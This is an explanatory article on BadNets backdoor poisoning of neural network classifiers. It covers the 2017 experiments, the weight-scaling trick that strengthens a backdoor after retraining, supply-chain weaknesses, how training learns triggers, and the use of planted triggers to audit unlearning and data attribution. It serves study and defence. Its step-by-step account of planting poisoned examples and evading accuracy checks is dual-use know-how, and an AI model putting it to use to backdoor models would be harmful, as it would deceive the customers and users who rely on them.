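# BadNets backdoor poisoning, and its use to test what a neural network has learned from particular data

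## What a backdoor in a neural network is, and why it can serve as a test

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network give an answer someone chose in advance (the target label) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in an input. On all other inputs, the network behaves as usual. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the best-known early demonstration, and its name for a backdoored network, a BadNet, is also used for the attack. In one of the paper's cases, a street-sign classifier reads ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

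Gu and colleagues presented backdoors as a security threat, and most later work has treated them as one. A smaller body of work uses them for measurement. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) put backdoors into networks so that an owner could later recognise a stolen copy. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) listed letting people check that a company had deleted their data from a model as one of the useful applications of backdoors.

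### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The function is determined by adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. An image network has millions of them.

Training sets those numbers. The trainer collects examples, each an input x with a label y, and picks a loss function, which is large when the network's output is far from the label and small when it is close. The training algorithm then looks for the parameters θ that make the total loss over the training set as small as possible:

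θ* = the θ that minimises Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. In practice, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, makes that change, and repeats with the next batch. It treats correct and wrong labels the same way, so wrong labels in the training set also affect the parameters.

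A large network can also reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so a low loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new inputs. The trainer or the customer therefore usually checks held-out accuracy, the fraction of labelled examples kept out of training that the network gets right. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer who has paid for a network accepts it only if its held-out accuracy reaches an agreed target.

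Training a neural network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so many people fine-tune instead. They take a network that someone else has trained and continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task, either adjusting all the weights a little or replacing and retraining only the last few layers. In 2017, this could cut training from weeks on many processors to a few hours on one.

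### The definition

Write f for an honestly trained network and g for the backdoored one. Let T be the trigger function, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger added: T(x) might be the image x with a white square in its corner, or the sentence x with an odd phrase in it. Let t be the target label. Then g has a backdoor if

- g(x) = f(x) on nearly all ordinary inputs x, and
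- g(T(x)) = t on nearly all inputs x, including those where f(T(x)) is something else.

Gu and colleagues originally defined a backdoor somewhat more broadly. Their trigger can be any secret property of an input, and the planted answer can vary with the input (the attacker might want to swap two labels) or be any wrong answer. Adi and colleagues don't require the inputs to share a pattern. Their trigger set is a list of inputs, each with its own wrong label, and the network must give those labels while staying accurate on all other inputs. The version with a trigger function and one target label has become standard, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still uses it.

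Held-out accuracy cannot reveal this kind of backdoor because the held-out examples do not contain the trigger, so g is about as accurate on them as f would be.

To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one doing the ordinary task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the ordinary answer when the second network detects the trigger. The attacker usually cannot deliver this combined network, because the customer has fixed the architecture. But the attacker can find weights that make the customer's architecture do both jobs, and training on poisoned data is one way to find them.

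### Planted examples, and three numbers that describe them

To plant a backdoor through data, someone takes a few training examples, applies T to each, changes their labels to t, and mixes them in with the rest. These are called planted examples, or poisoned examples when the planter is hostile. In a variant called clean-label planting, the planter adds the trigger but leaves the labels correct, which makes the examples much harder to spot by eye. This variant typically requires more planted examples, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

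Three quantities recur in nearly every experiment with backdoors. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give formulas for all three, under slightly different names:

- poison fraction = planted examples ÷ all training examples
- clean accuracy = the probability that g(x) = y, for a test input x with true label y and no trigger
- trigger success rate = the probability that g(T(x)) = t, for a test input x with the trigger added

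In a toy example, a training set holds ten photographs of cats and dogs. The planter puts a yellow square on one of the dogs and relabels it "cat", so the poison fraction is 10%. After training, the planter tests the network on ten new photographs, eight of dogs and two of cats. Without the square, the network labels nine correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. With the square on all ten, it labels nine "cat", so the trigger success rate is 90%. A real network would need far more than ten photographs to learn much, but all three figures are calculated the same way.

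That second 90% slightly overstates the backdoor's effect. Two of the photographs were of cats, so a perfectly accurate network trained without the yellow square would have answered "cat" for both and scored 20%. An experimenter can leave out the images that already belong to the target class, which here gives seven out of eight. Even then, the network may mistake some dogs for cats for reasons unrelated to the square, so a trigger success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for a network trained without the trigger.

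### Two attacks that resemble it

Adversarial examples also make a network give wrong answers to doctored inputs. The attacker leaves training alone and looks for a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes an ordinary network get it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. The change usually has to suit the particular input, whereas a single backdoor trigger works on all inputs.

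A backdoor is hardest to distinguish from a universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that fools an unpoisoned network on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor, and the two do look alike from the outside. But an attacker has to compute a patch from the network's existing weaknesses, while someone planting a backdoor can pick any trigger and let training create the response to it. This difference matters for measurement. There is no particular reason for an unpoisoned network to react to a pattern chosen at random before training, but if someone produces the pattern only after seeing the finished network, its success shows nothing about the training data.

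Ordinary poisoning also tampers with training data, but it aims to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning. In one early case, spam messages filled with words from legitimate mail led a filter trained on them to block mail that people wanted. Such attacks usually show up in routine accuracy figures because they are meant to lower them. A backdoor leaves those figures unchanged, and it requires someone to put the trigger into an input after training as well as into the training data. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. This requirement is a burden for an attacker but adds little work for a tester, who will query the model anyway.

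### Who can plant a backdoor, and from where

Gu and colleagues studied two settings. In outsourced training, a customer sends a company a description of the network and a training set, and gets trained parameters back. The company can do anything in between, including adding poisoned examples, changing the learning algorithm's settings, or writing weights in by hand. In the other setting, the customer downloads a ready-made network from a public repository and fine-tunes it. The network's maker has full control only until release, so the backdoor has to survive the customer's fine-tuning.

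Later work added a setting in which the planter can only contribute data. Someone else combines it with other people's data, chooses the network and trains it. Gao and colleagues point to datasets that depend on volunteers or on material from the internet, such as the web pages on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2. A user who uploads photographs to a commercial service is in the same position. Contributors cannot see the other data or change the network's weights directly, and after training they can usually only send the model inputs and read its answers.

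This weakest position, in which the planter can only supply training examples, is the one that suits a test. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoned data, malicious code and direct changes to the weights. A network's response to the trigger doesn't show which of these the planter used, so it can be traced to the examples only if the planter had no access to the code or weights. Researchers who train the network themselves can get the same guarantee by changing only the data.

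### Two questions about training data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The demand comes largely from privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. Let D be the training set and F the forget set, the examples to remove. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one retrained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if the two distributions are close by some stated measure. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Retraining is the obvious exact method, but it takes so much computation that researchers have proposed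 many approximate methods that need less.

By this definition, a model that declines to answer has not necessarily forgotten anything. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. After "unlearning", it no longer answers those problems, but it may keep a general skill it learned from them that a retrained model would lack.

Data attribution is the task of determining how much each training example contributed to something the model does. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe it as dividing credit and blame among the examples. The most direct method, leave-one-out, is to train one model with the example and another without it, then compare the two on the input of interest. This takes an extra training run for every example, which is impractical for a large dataset. It can also miss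 examples that act together, since a group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' effects. Most methods therefore estimate these effects. *MAGIC* (2025) states the aim as a function that predicts the model's behaviour from the choice of training data, without retraining.

Answering both questions means comparing the trained model with one trained without the data in question, and that second model usually does not exist.

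### Why the planted behaviour is evidence

Ordinary data give little help in guessing what that missing model would do. Suppose a user has contributed a hundred correctly labelled photographs of dogs and wants to know whether a service trained on them. The service's model labels them "dog", but a model that had never seen them very probably would too, because it would have learned about dogs from everyone else's photographs. Statistical methods exist for detecting unaltered training examples, but Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, judged them too inaccurate for a user in this position, because nobody had altered the data beforehand.

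Now suppose the user had put a yellow square on half of the photographs and labelled those "cat". Nothing in anyone else's data connects yellow squares with cats. A model trained without these examples will still label most dogs "dog", with or without the square, while a model that learned from enough of them will label dogs with the square "cat". The user knows which examples carry the trigger, because nobody else added it, and can predict fairly well what a model trained without them would do. When the predictions for training with and without the examples are far apart, the model's actual outputs are evidence about whether those examples shaped it.

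In the scheme of Sommer and colleagues, each user picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps them private. To estimate how often a model not trained on their data would give the target label, the user can try the trigger on the service's model before handing over any data, or later try a different pattern that was never in the data. Either method gives a baseline rate, and statistics then determine how many queries are needed to distinguish it from the rate for the real trigger after training. The baseline guards against a badly chosen trigger. For example, if the trigger were a pair of sunglasses and the target label a film star who always wears them, a face recogniser might give that label even if it had not been trained on the user's data.

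Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, call these planted signals active fingerprints, because someone prepares them before training instead of looking for traces afterwards. What a tester can learn from them depends on what the tester already knows. A dataset owner knows the mark and wants to find out whether a company trained on the dataset. Someone studying an unlearning method knows that the model trained on the planted examples, uses them as the forget set, and checks whether the model stops giving the planted answer. Someone testing a data attribution method knows that the planted examples caused the behavior, and checks whether the method ranks them near the top. A privacy auditor inserts only a few records and measures how reliably an outsider can tell that they were in the training data.

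The test gives stronger evidence that a user's data still affects the model than that it no longer does. If a provider says it has deleted the data but the model still answers "cat" for nearly every image with a yellow square, there are few innocent explanations. If the model has stopped doing so, the provider may have retrained it without the data, or may have found the trigger and trained the model to ignore it, without removing what the model learned from the user's other photographs.

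## The BadNets experiments of 2017

A trigger can serve as evidence only if training reliably teaches the network to respond to it without changing the network's ordinary behaviour. Gu and colleagues tested this on three tasks: reading handwritten digits, detecting American road signs, and detecting Swedish road signs with a network built for American ones. They published the experiments in 2017 and a more detailed journal version in 2019. In Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI's decisions*, Dolan-Gavitt said people were increasingly paying others to train their networks, which had "set off alarm bells".

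The attacker in these experiments is therefore whoever trains the network. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data in every experiment, but in some of the digit attacks the training error did not settle until they also changed settings such as the step size (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). They don't say which attacks needed this. A user who only marks some photographs and hands them over cannot change these settings, so the success rates below are for an attacker with more control than such a user has.

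### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017) describes each image as a 28 × 28 grid of grey values. Gu and colleagues used a small convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time. It slides small filters across the image to detect local shapes, then passes the results to fully connected layers, which assign a class. When trained on clean data, the network classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They used the same architecture in every attack.

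"BadNets" describes two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. It reports that this corner is dark in every original image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to read a 7 with the bright pixel as an 8. One planted example takes four steps:

1. Pick a training image at random, say a 7. It consists of 784 numbers, and the one for the bottom right pixel is dark.
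2. Copy the image and change that one number to bright.
3. Label the copy "8".
4. Add the copy to the training set, leaving the original in place with its label "7".

The training set now contains two images that differ in one of their 784 pixel values and have different labels. Because the attacker adds copies and removes nothing, the poison fraction cannot exceed 50%, which is reached when every image is copied.

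In a single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to classify one chosen digit as another when the trigger is present. This is narrower than the standard goal, which covers every input. Gu and colleagues trained a network with the single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 possible digit pairs. On clean images, these networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained network. The worst made only 17 more mistakes per 10,000 images than the honestly trained network.

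The backdoored networks' error on triggered images, the share that did not get the planted label, was at most 0.09%. That maximum comes from the attack that turned 1s into 5s, and it corresponds to one of the 1,135 images of the digit 1 in the test set.

In the all-to-all attack, the trigger should make the network label every digit as the next one up, a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. This is harder than giving one fixed answer whenever the pixel is bright, because the network still has to recognize the digit. Gu and colleagues trained the same small network to do it. On average, it failed to give the planted label for only 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data. The difference is a few images, so it is not evidence that the poisoning improved accuracy.

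The paper does not report how the honest network reads digits with the bright pixel, a comparison needed to test whether the poisoning caused the errors. The omission matters little here, because the honest network reads 99.5% of digits correctly and is unlikely to call nearly every 7 an 8 because of one bright pixel in the corner.

Gu and colleagues also tested poison fractions of 10%, 33% and 50%. With more poisoned examples, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean ones rose, but both stayed at around 1% or lower. They conclude that poisoning only 10% of the training set is sufficient. They didn't test smaller fractions, so the experiment doesn't show how few poisoned examples would be enough.

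### American road signs

Unlike a digit, which fills its image, a road sign may appear anywhere in a photograph taken from a car, at any size and at an angle. To find and classify the signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, then one of the best systems for detecting objects in images. Its convolutional layers extract features from the photograph. A second part uses these features to propose boxes that may contain a sign, and a third classifies the sign, if any, in each box. The dataset had 8,612 images, with a box and a label for each sign, and the detector had to classify each sign as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign.

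The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. To make a planted example, the attacker scaled the sticker in proportion to the sign's bounding box in the dataset, pasted it onto the lower part of the sign and changed the label. The dataset doesn't record the angle of each sign, so the pasted stickers did not tilt with the signs.

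Gu and colleagues trained two networks for each sticker. One was meant to classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. The other was meant to give any sign with the sticker a wrong label, chosen at random during poisoning.

When Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg released their code, they included results from a second run of the stop-sign attack, which used a slightly different implementation and a different split between training and test images. The table shows the results of both runs in per cent.

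| Network | Speed-limit signs read correctly, paper | Same, second run | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits, paper | Same, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 88.3 | 83.3 | not given | under 1.5 |
| Yellow square | 82.9 | 82.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Bomb | 76.3 | 84.1 | 94.2 | 91.9 |
| Flower | 84.7 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 |

The second run provides a comparison missing from the paper. A detector trained without the poisoned examples mistakes a stop sign with a sticker for a speed-limit sign less than 1.5% of the time. The backdoored networks make this error at least 90% of the time, so the poisoned examples account for nearly all of it. All three stickers worked about equally well, which fits the idea that training can make a network respond to almost any trigger an attacker chooses.

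The paper's summary puts the loss of accuracy on clean images at under 1%, but the results varied more than that. Averaged over all signs, the baseline detector, trained on clean data, was right 90.0% of the time. The yellow-square network scored 89.3% and the flower network 90.2%, but the bomb network scored 87.1%, and on speed-limit signs it was 12 points worse than the baseline. The attack probably didn't cause that drop, even though "speed limit" was also the target label, because in the second run the bomb network read speed-limit signs slightly better than the baseline did. The baseline's score on these signs fell by five points between the runs. When detectors trained on clean data vary this much, a customer can't treat a loss of a few points as a sign of tampering.

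The paper reports figures for the random-label attack only with the yellow square. The backdoored network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. A network trained without poisoned data classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, eight points below its accuracy on clean signs, perhaps because the square hides part of the sign. Guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time, so to score as low as 1.3%, the backdoored network must still recognise the sign and then give a wrong answer.

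All of these stickers were added to the photographs digitally. To test whether a physical object would also work, Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but it does show that a rule learned from digitally added squares can respond to a physical note.

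### Retraining for Swedish signs

In the third experiment, the victim downloads the American detector and adapts it to Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. Following common practice, the victim keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and replaces the three fully connected layers at the end with new ones trained from scratch. The new final layer has five outputs instead of three because the Swedish dataset has five categories of sign.

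This procedure removes the part of the network that connected the trigger to an answer, and nothing in the Swedish data trains the new layers to connect the trigger to anything. Only the older layers' response to the trigger can remain. Gu and colleagues therefore had no target label in this experiment. They counted the attack as a success if the new network was accurate on clean Swedish signs and inaccurate on signs with the trigger.

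The backdoored Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, 2.2 points more than a Swedish network built from the American network with no backdoor, so a user choosing between the two on this accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy was 61.6%.

The size of this effect depends on the comparison. The backdoored network's accuracy falls 13.3 points when the trigger appears, but the honest network's accuracy also falls, from 72.7% to 70.2% overall and by 17 points on warning signs alone. On the same triggered signs, the backdoored network is 8.6 points less accurate than the honest one. The backdoor is weaker here than in the American detector, which was wrong on almost every triggered sign. The Swedish network still gets most triggered signs right. Gu and colleagues also report no repeated runs. The backdoored network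 happened to be 2.2 points more accurate than the honest one on clean signs, which gives some idea of how much two such networks may differ for reasons other than the backdoor.

To get a stronger effect, they edited the weights. They had found three groups of neurons in the American network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Before releasing the network, the attacker multiplies the weights and biases that feed these neurons by a factor k, so that they respond more strongly to the trigger. The victim then retrains the last layers as before. Gu and colleagues repeated this for several values of k, with these results, again in per cent:

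| Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Points below honest network, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | – |
| Backdoored, unedited (k = 1) | 74.9 | 61.6 | 8.6 |
| k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 20.5 |
| k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 25.1 |
| k = 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 29.7 |
| k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 35.9 |
| k = 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 39.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop for the retrained detector. This matches the row for k = 20, where the weights were also edited by hand, though readers could easily attribute it to poisoning the data and retraining alone. Without the editing, the drop is 8.6 points.

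The paper's text gives the loss of clean accuracy at k = 20 as 3%, but its table shows a larger loss of 4.4 points relative to the honest network and 6.6 points relative to the unedited backdoored network. An attacker worried about being caught might prefer k = 10, which achieves most of the attack's effect with clean accuracy only 1.4 points below the honest network's. The largest factors reduce accuracy on ordinary signs so much that the victim might well look for another network.

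Someone who planted a trigger through data alone could at best achieve the unedited result. This experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that triggers can be used to trace data through a network that someone has rebuilt for a different task.

### The model supply chain

The Swedish experiment matters in practice only if people download networks from strangers and retrain them. Gu and colleagues argued that people do this, citing popular tutorials that recommend it and a paper on reusing trained networks that already had more than 1,300 citations. They called the route from a network's maker to its user the model supply chain, by analogy with physical goods, and looked for places along it where an attacker could swap in a backdoored network.

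The main example in BadNets was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of 39 networks in 2017. A user found a network on a wiki page and followed a link to a description, which linked to the file of weights on another server. The description was supposed to include a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An attacker could edit the wiki, break into the server, or replace the file during download if the connection was not encrypted. Comparing hashes would expose a replaced file, unless the attacker had also written the description and supplied a matching hash.

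In the 2019 version, Gu and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 descriptions they examined had no hash. One popular network had a hash that did not match its file. They thought the maker had probably forgotten to update it, but none of the 25 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch, which suggests that hardly anyone was checking. Caffe had a script that downloaded networks and checked their hashes correctly, but it failed on 22 of the 27. Keras, another popular framework, had a bug that made it skip the check. When Gu and colleagues replaced a correct hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the network.

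The BadNets researchers recommended that makers sign their networks digitally, as software publishers do, so that users can confirm who made a file and that nobody has changed it since. Dolan-Gavitt commented in NYU's *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable 'Backdoors'* (2017) that no one seemed to be thinking about the problem. General signing tools took several more years to appear. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced one that works for models of any format and size, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle adopted it for their model collections.

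The supply chain has since become far larger. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the biggest collection, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project, and another 419 models that people had made by fine-tuning flagged ones. They also examined how 1,156 program files used the flagged models, and found no recurring pattern of checking where a model came from.

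These counts do not measure how common BadNets are, because the scanner looks for things such as malicious code that runs when a user opens the file, or a hidden addition to the network's structure. A network with a backdoor learned from data has neither. Its architecture is standard, and its file contains ordinary weights with unusual values. Nguyen and colleagues do show that people still commonly use downloaded networks without checking their origin, a habit that worried Gu and colleagues.

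A signature would not show that a network is free of backdoors either, since a dishonest maker can sign a backdoored network as easily as a clean one. The customer could then rely only on the accuracy test, and most of the backdoored networks in these experiments would have passed any accuracy target that their clean counterparts beat by a small margin.

Gu and colleagues suggested looking for parts of a network that never become active on the held-out images, since these might respond only to a trigger. By 2019 other researchers had proposed several defences. Some required the customer to retrain the network, which takes the computation the customer had wanted to avoid. Gu and colleagues noted that another required examples both with and without the trigger. A customer who has bought a network from a dishonest company has no triggered examples, but someone who planted the trigger as a test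 can make as many as they like.

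## How training turns a trigger into a rule

In the BadNets experiments, Gu and colleagues supplied only images and labels, and ordinary training produced a rule linking a bright pixel or a sticker to a wrong answer. The rule forms because of how gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss, adds up the effects of many examples. This also helps explain why some triggers fail.

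### Why gradient descent picks up the trigger

Take the photographs of cats and dogs again, with a yellow square on some dogs that the planter has labelled "cat". A very simple classifier might multiply each feature of a photograph by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability p that the animal is a cat. With the usual loss for such a classifier, each example pushes a feature's weight by an amount proportional to

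(y − p) × the feature's value

where y is 1 for the label "cat" and 0 for "dog". A training step adds up these pushes and moves the weight accordingly.

Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary photographs, split equally between the two animals, and 100 planted ones. At the start, p is 0.5 for every photograph. Let one feature be 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. Each planted photograph pushes this feature's weight up by 0.5, so together they push it up by 50. The ordinary photographs have no square, so they don't push this weight up or down.

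An ear shape that scores +1 in 51% of cats and −1 in the other 49%, with the reverse for dogs, is a weak clue about the animals themselves. Most of the pushes on its weight cancel out, so all 10,000 ordinary photographs together raise it by 100. That averages 0.01 per photograph, a fiftieth of what each planted photograph adds to the square's weight.

The planted photographs conflict with the others in one way, because they show dogs but are labelled as something else. As the network gets better at recognising dogs, it becomes more confident that these are dogs too, and its loss on them rises. Reducing the weight of the dog features would lower that loss but raise the loss on thousands of ordinary dog photographs. Memorising the planted photographs would take a separate adjustment for each one. Raising the weight of the square lowers the loss on all of them at once, without raising it on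 the other photographs. If a dog's other features contribute −3 to the total, the square's weight must exceed 3 to change the answer, and training keeps raising it until the planted photographs have a low loss. The square then also outweighs the dog features in new photographs.

A deep network must learn to detect a yellow square, but its gradients show the same pattern. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a faint image blended into the whole photograph as the trigger. For each parameter, they compared the average gradient with how much the gradient varied between examples. Gradients from planted examples were much more consistent with one another than those from ordinary examples, especially early in training, and were also larger. They attribute the consistency to the shared target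 label. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, however, there were too few planted examples to dominate the updates.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested whether the trigger is also simpler to learn. They added a two-layer side branch to a deeper network and averaged the two branches' predictions. Early in training, the side branch had a higher trigger success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main branch. Both branches received error signals of about the same size at the start. Within six epochs (full passes through the training data), the signal from BadNets examples was over 20 times as large in the side branch as in the main branch, while the signals from ordinary examples stayed about equal.

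The side branch had a layer designed to focus on distinctive regions of the image, so its tendency to pick up triggers was partly built in. Zhu and colleagues note that the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too unless the trainer intervenes. Their defence does this by steering planted examples into the side branch and then deleting that branch.

### What the rule looks like inside a network

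In a linear classifier, the rule is visible in the weights. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained one to distinguish handwritten 7s from 1s, using a small patch in the lower right corner as the trigger. The poisoned classifier had large weights in that corner.

Gu and colleagues looked for something similar in their convolutional networks. The first layer of the digit network has 16 filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels. In the networks trained for the all-to-all attack, some of these filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, whether it was the single pixel or the pattern.

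They found no such filters in the road-sign networks, which they think is partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. The early layers of an image network typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The road-sign networks may build up their trigger detectors over several layers in the same way.

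Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found them by comparing the layer's average activity on clean images and on images with the trigger, and later edited their weights. The activity of the other neurons hardly changed. These three groups also responded to the trigger on Swedish signs after the victim had retrained the later layers.

The BadNets paper describes these neurons as active if and only if the trigger is present, but at least some of them probably respond to ordinary signs as well. The later editing experiment multiplied their incoming weights and biases by a positive factor, and clean accuracy fell steadily as the factor rose. If the neurons' output were zero on every clean image, this change would have left it at zero, and clean accuracy should have stayed about the same.

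Wu and colleagues used a more systematic measure. They showed a network equal numbers of clean and triggered images, found the images that activated each neuron most strongly, and calculated what share of them had the trigger. A layer's score was the highest share among its neurons. Across three network designs, higher scores went with higher trigger success rates. In one design, VGG19, the scores varied widely between datasets and attacks and were sometimes low even in the last layers. Scores were more stable in the other two designs, which have connections that let signals skip layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the response to the trigger.

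The rule may also include the trigger's position. When Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a patch in the top left corner, a patch in the top right corner also activated the backdoor, but patches in the bottom corners did not. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Networks generally responded to a wider range of altered triggers when the poison fraction was higher. A tester therefore can't assume that a network trained with the trigger in one fixed position will still respond after someone crops or moves the trigger.

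### How quickly networks learn the trigger

If planted examples push the weights so consistently, a network should learn them early. Li, Lyu and colleagues reported this effect in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) and built a defence on it. The defence sets aside examples whose loss falls unusually fast at the start of training, then trains the network to unlearn them.

Wu and colleagues later checked the claim on CIFAR-10 with three attacks. In most runs, the loss fell faster on planted examples than on ordinary ones, and the difference grew with the poison fraction and the strength of the trigger. The exceptions were some BadNets runs, in which the loss fell more slowly on planted examples, although the finished network still had a high trigger success rate. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is data augmentation, which makes random changes, such as cropping, to the training images. A small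 patch may not survive these changes often enough for the network to learn it quickly.

A defence that relies on speed can therefore fail. In one test with a clean-label attack, the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues set aside 500 examples. None of them were planted when the poison fraction was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often a network forgot a training example, meaning that it predicted the example's given label in one epoch and a different label in the next. Networks forgot planted examples less often as the poison fraction and trigger strength increased. But they forgot them less often than ordinary examples only when both were high enough. With a faint or rare trigger, the network may repeatedly learn and lose the rule during much of its training.

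In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets examples. They plotted its last hidden layer as a flat map, on which images that the network represents similarly lie close together. The BadNets images quickly formed their own group, which split into smaller groups later in training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the network first learning the trigger and then distinguishing what the pictures show.

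They also estimated the mutual information between the input and this layer, which measures how much the layer's activity reveals about the original image. It was higher for the planted BadNets images than for ordinary ones, which fits the idea that the network keeps both the patch and the picture behind it. When the trigger was instead a faint image blended over the whole photograph, the mutual information fell almost to zero for the planted images, as if the network had kept the trigger and discarded the rest.

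From these measurements, Liu and colleagues calculated a score for how far the target class departs from the other classes during training. A low score means the attack is hard to detect this way. BadNets had the lowest score of six attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, although a person can easily see its patch. In two other settings, it had the second-lowest score, after a clean-label attack that used a different poison fraction.

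Liu and colleagues found that networks learn the BadNets trigger early. They used no data augmentation, so their finding is compatible with Wu and colleagues' explanation for the slow runs, but it doesn't confirm that explanation because the two experiments differed in other ways too. The evidence from the maps is also mixed. Zhu and colleagues drew a similar map for a network trained from scratch on BadNets data and found the planted and ordinary images highly entangled. The planted images were more separate in a network that had already been trained on other pictures. These maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so their groups are only rough evidence of how a network stores a rule.

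### More flexible models learn triggers more easily

In the yellow square example, the square's weight had to grow until it outweighed the evidence for "dog". Trainers often add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. This penalty should make a trigger harder to learn.

Cinà and colleagues tested this by introducing the planted examples gradually. They trained each classifier to minimise

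loss on ordinary examples + q × loss on planted examples + λ × size of the weights

where q runs from 0 (planted examples ignored) to 1 (full weight), and a larger λ means stronger regularisation. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against q. If the curve drops steeply, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the planted examples count for little. The backdoor learning slope is the steepness at q = 0, rescaled so that values near 1 mean very fast learning and 0 means none. It is closely related to influence scores, which estimate how much one training example affects one prediction.

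For simple classifiers on two-class tasks, the curves dropped faster with weaker regularisation, more planted examples, or a larger or more visible trigger. Some strongly regularised classifiers learned the ordinary task well but largely failed to learn the backdoor, though fewer did so when the trigger was stronger. Linear classifiers had to increase their weights to learn the backdoor, as the example suggests, while more flexible classifiers could learn it without changing the size of their weights much.

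Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on photographs in ten classes. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Network | Epochs | Trigger success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Trigger success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6 | 95.9 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6 | 97.4 | 88.9 | 97.2 |
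| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 95.1 | 98.9 |

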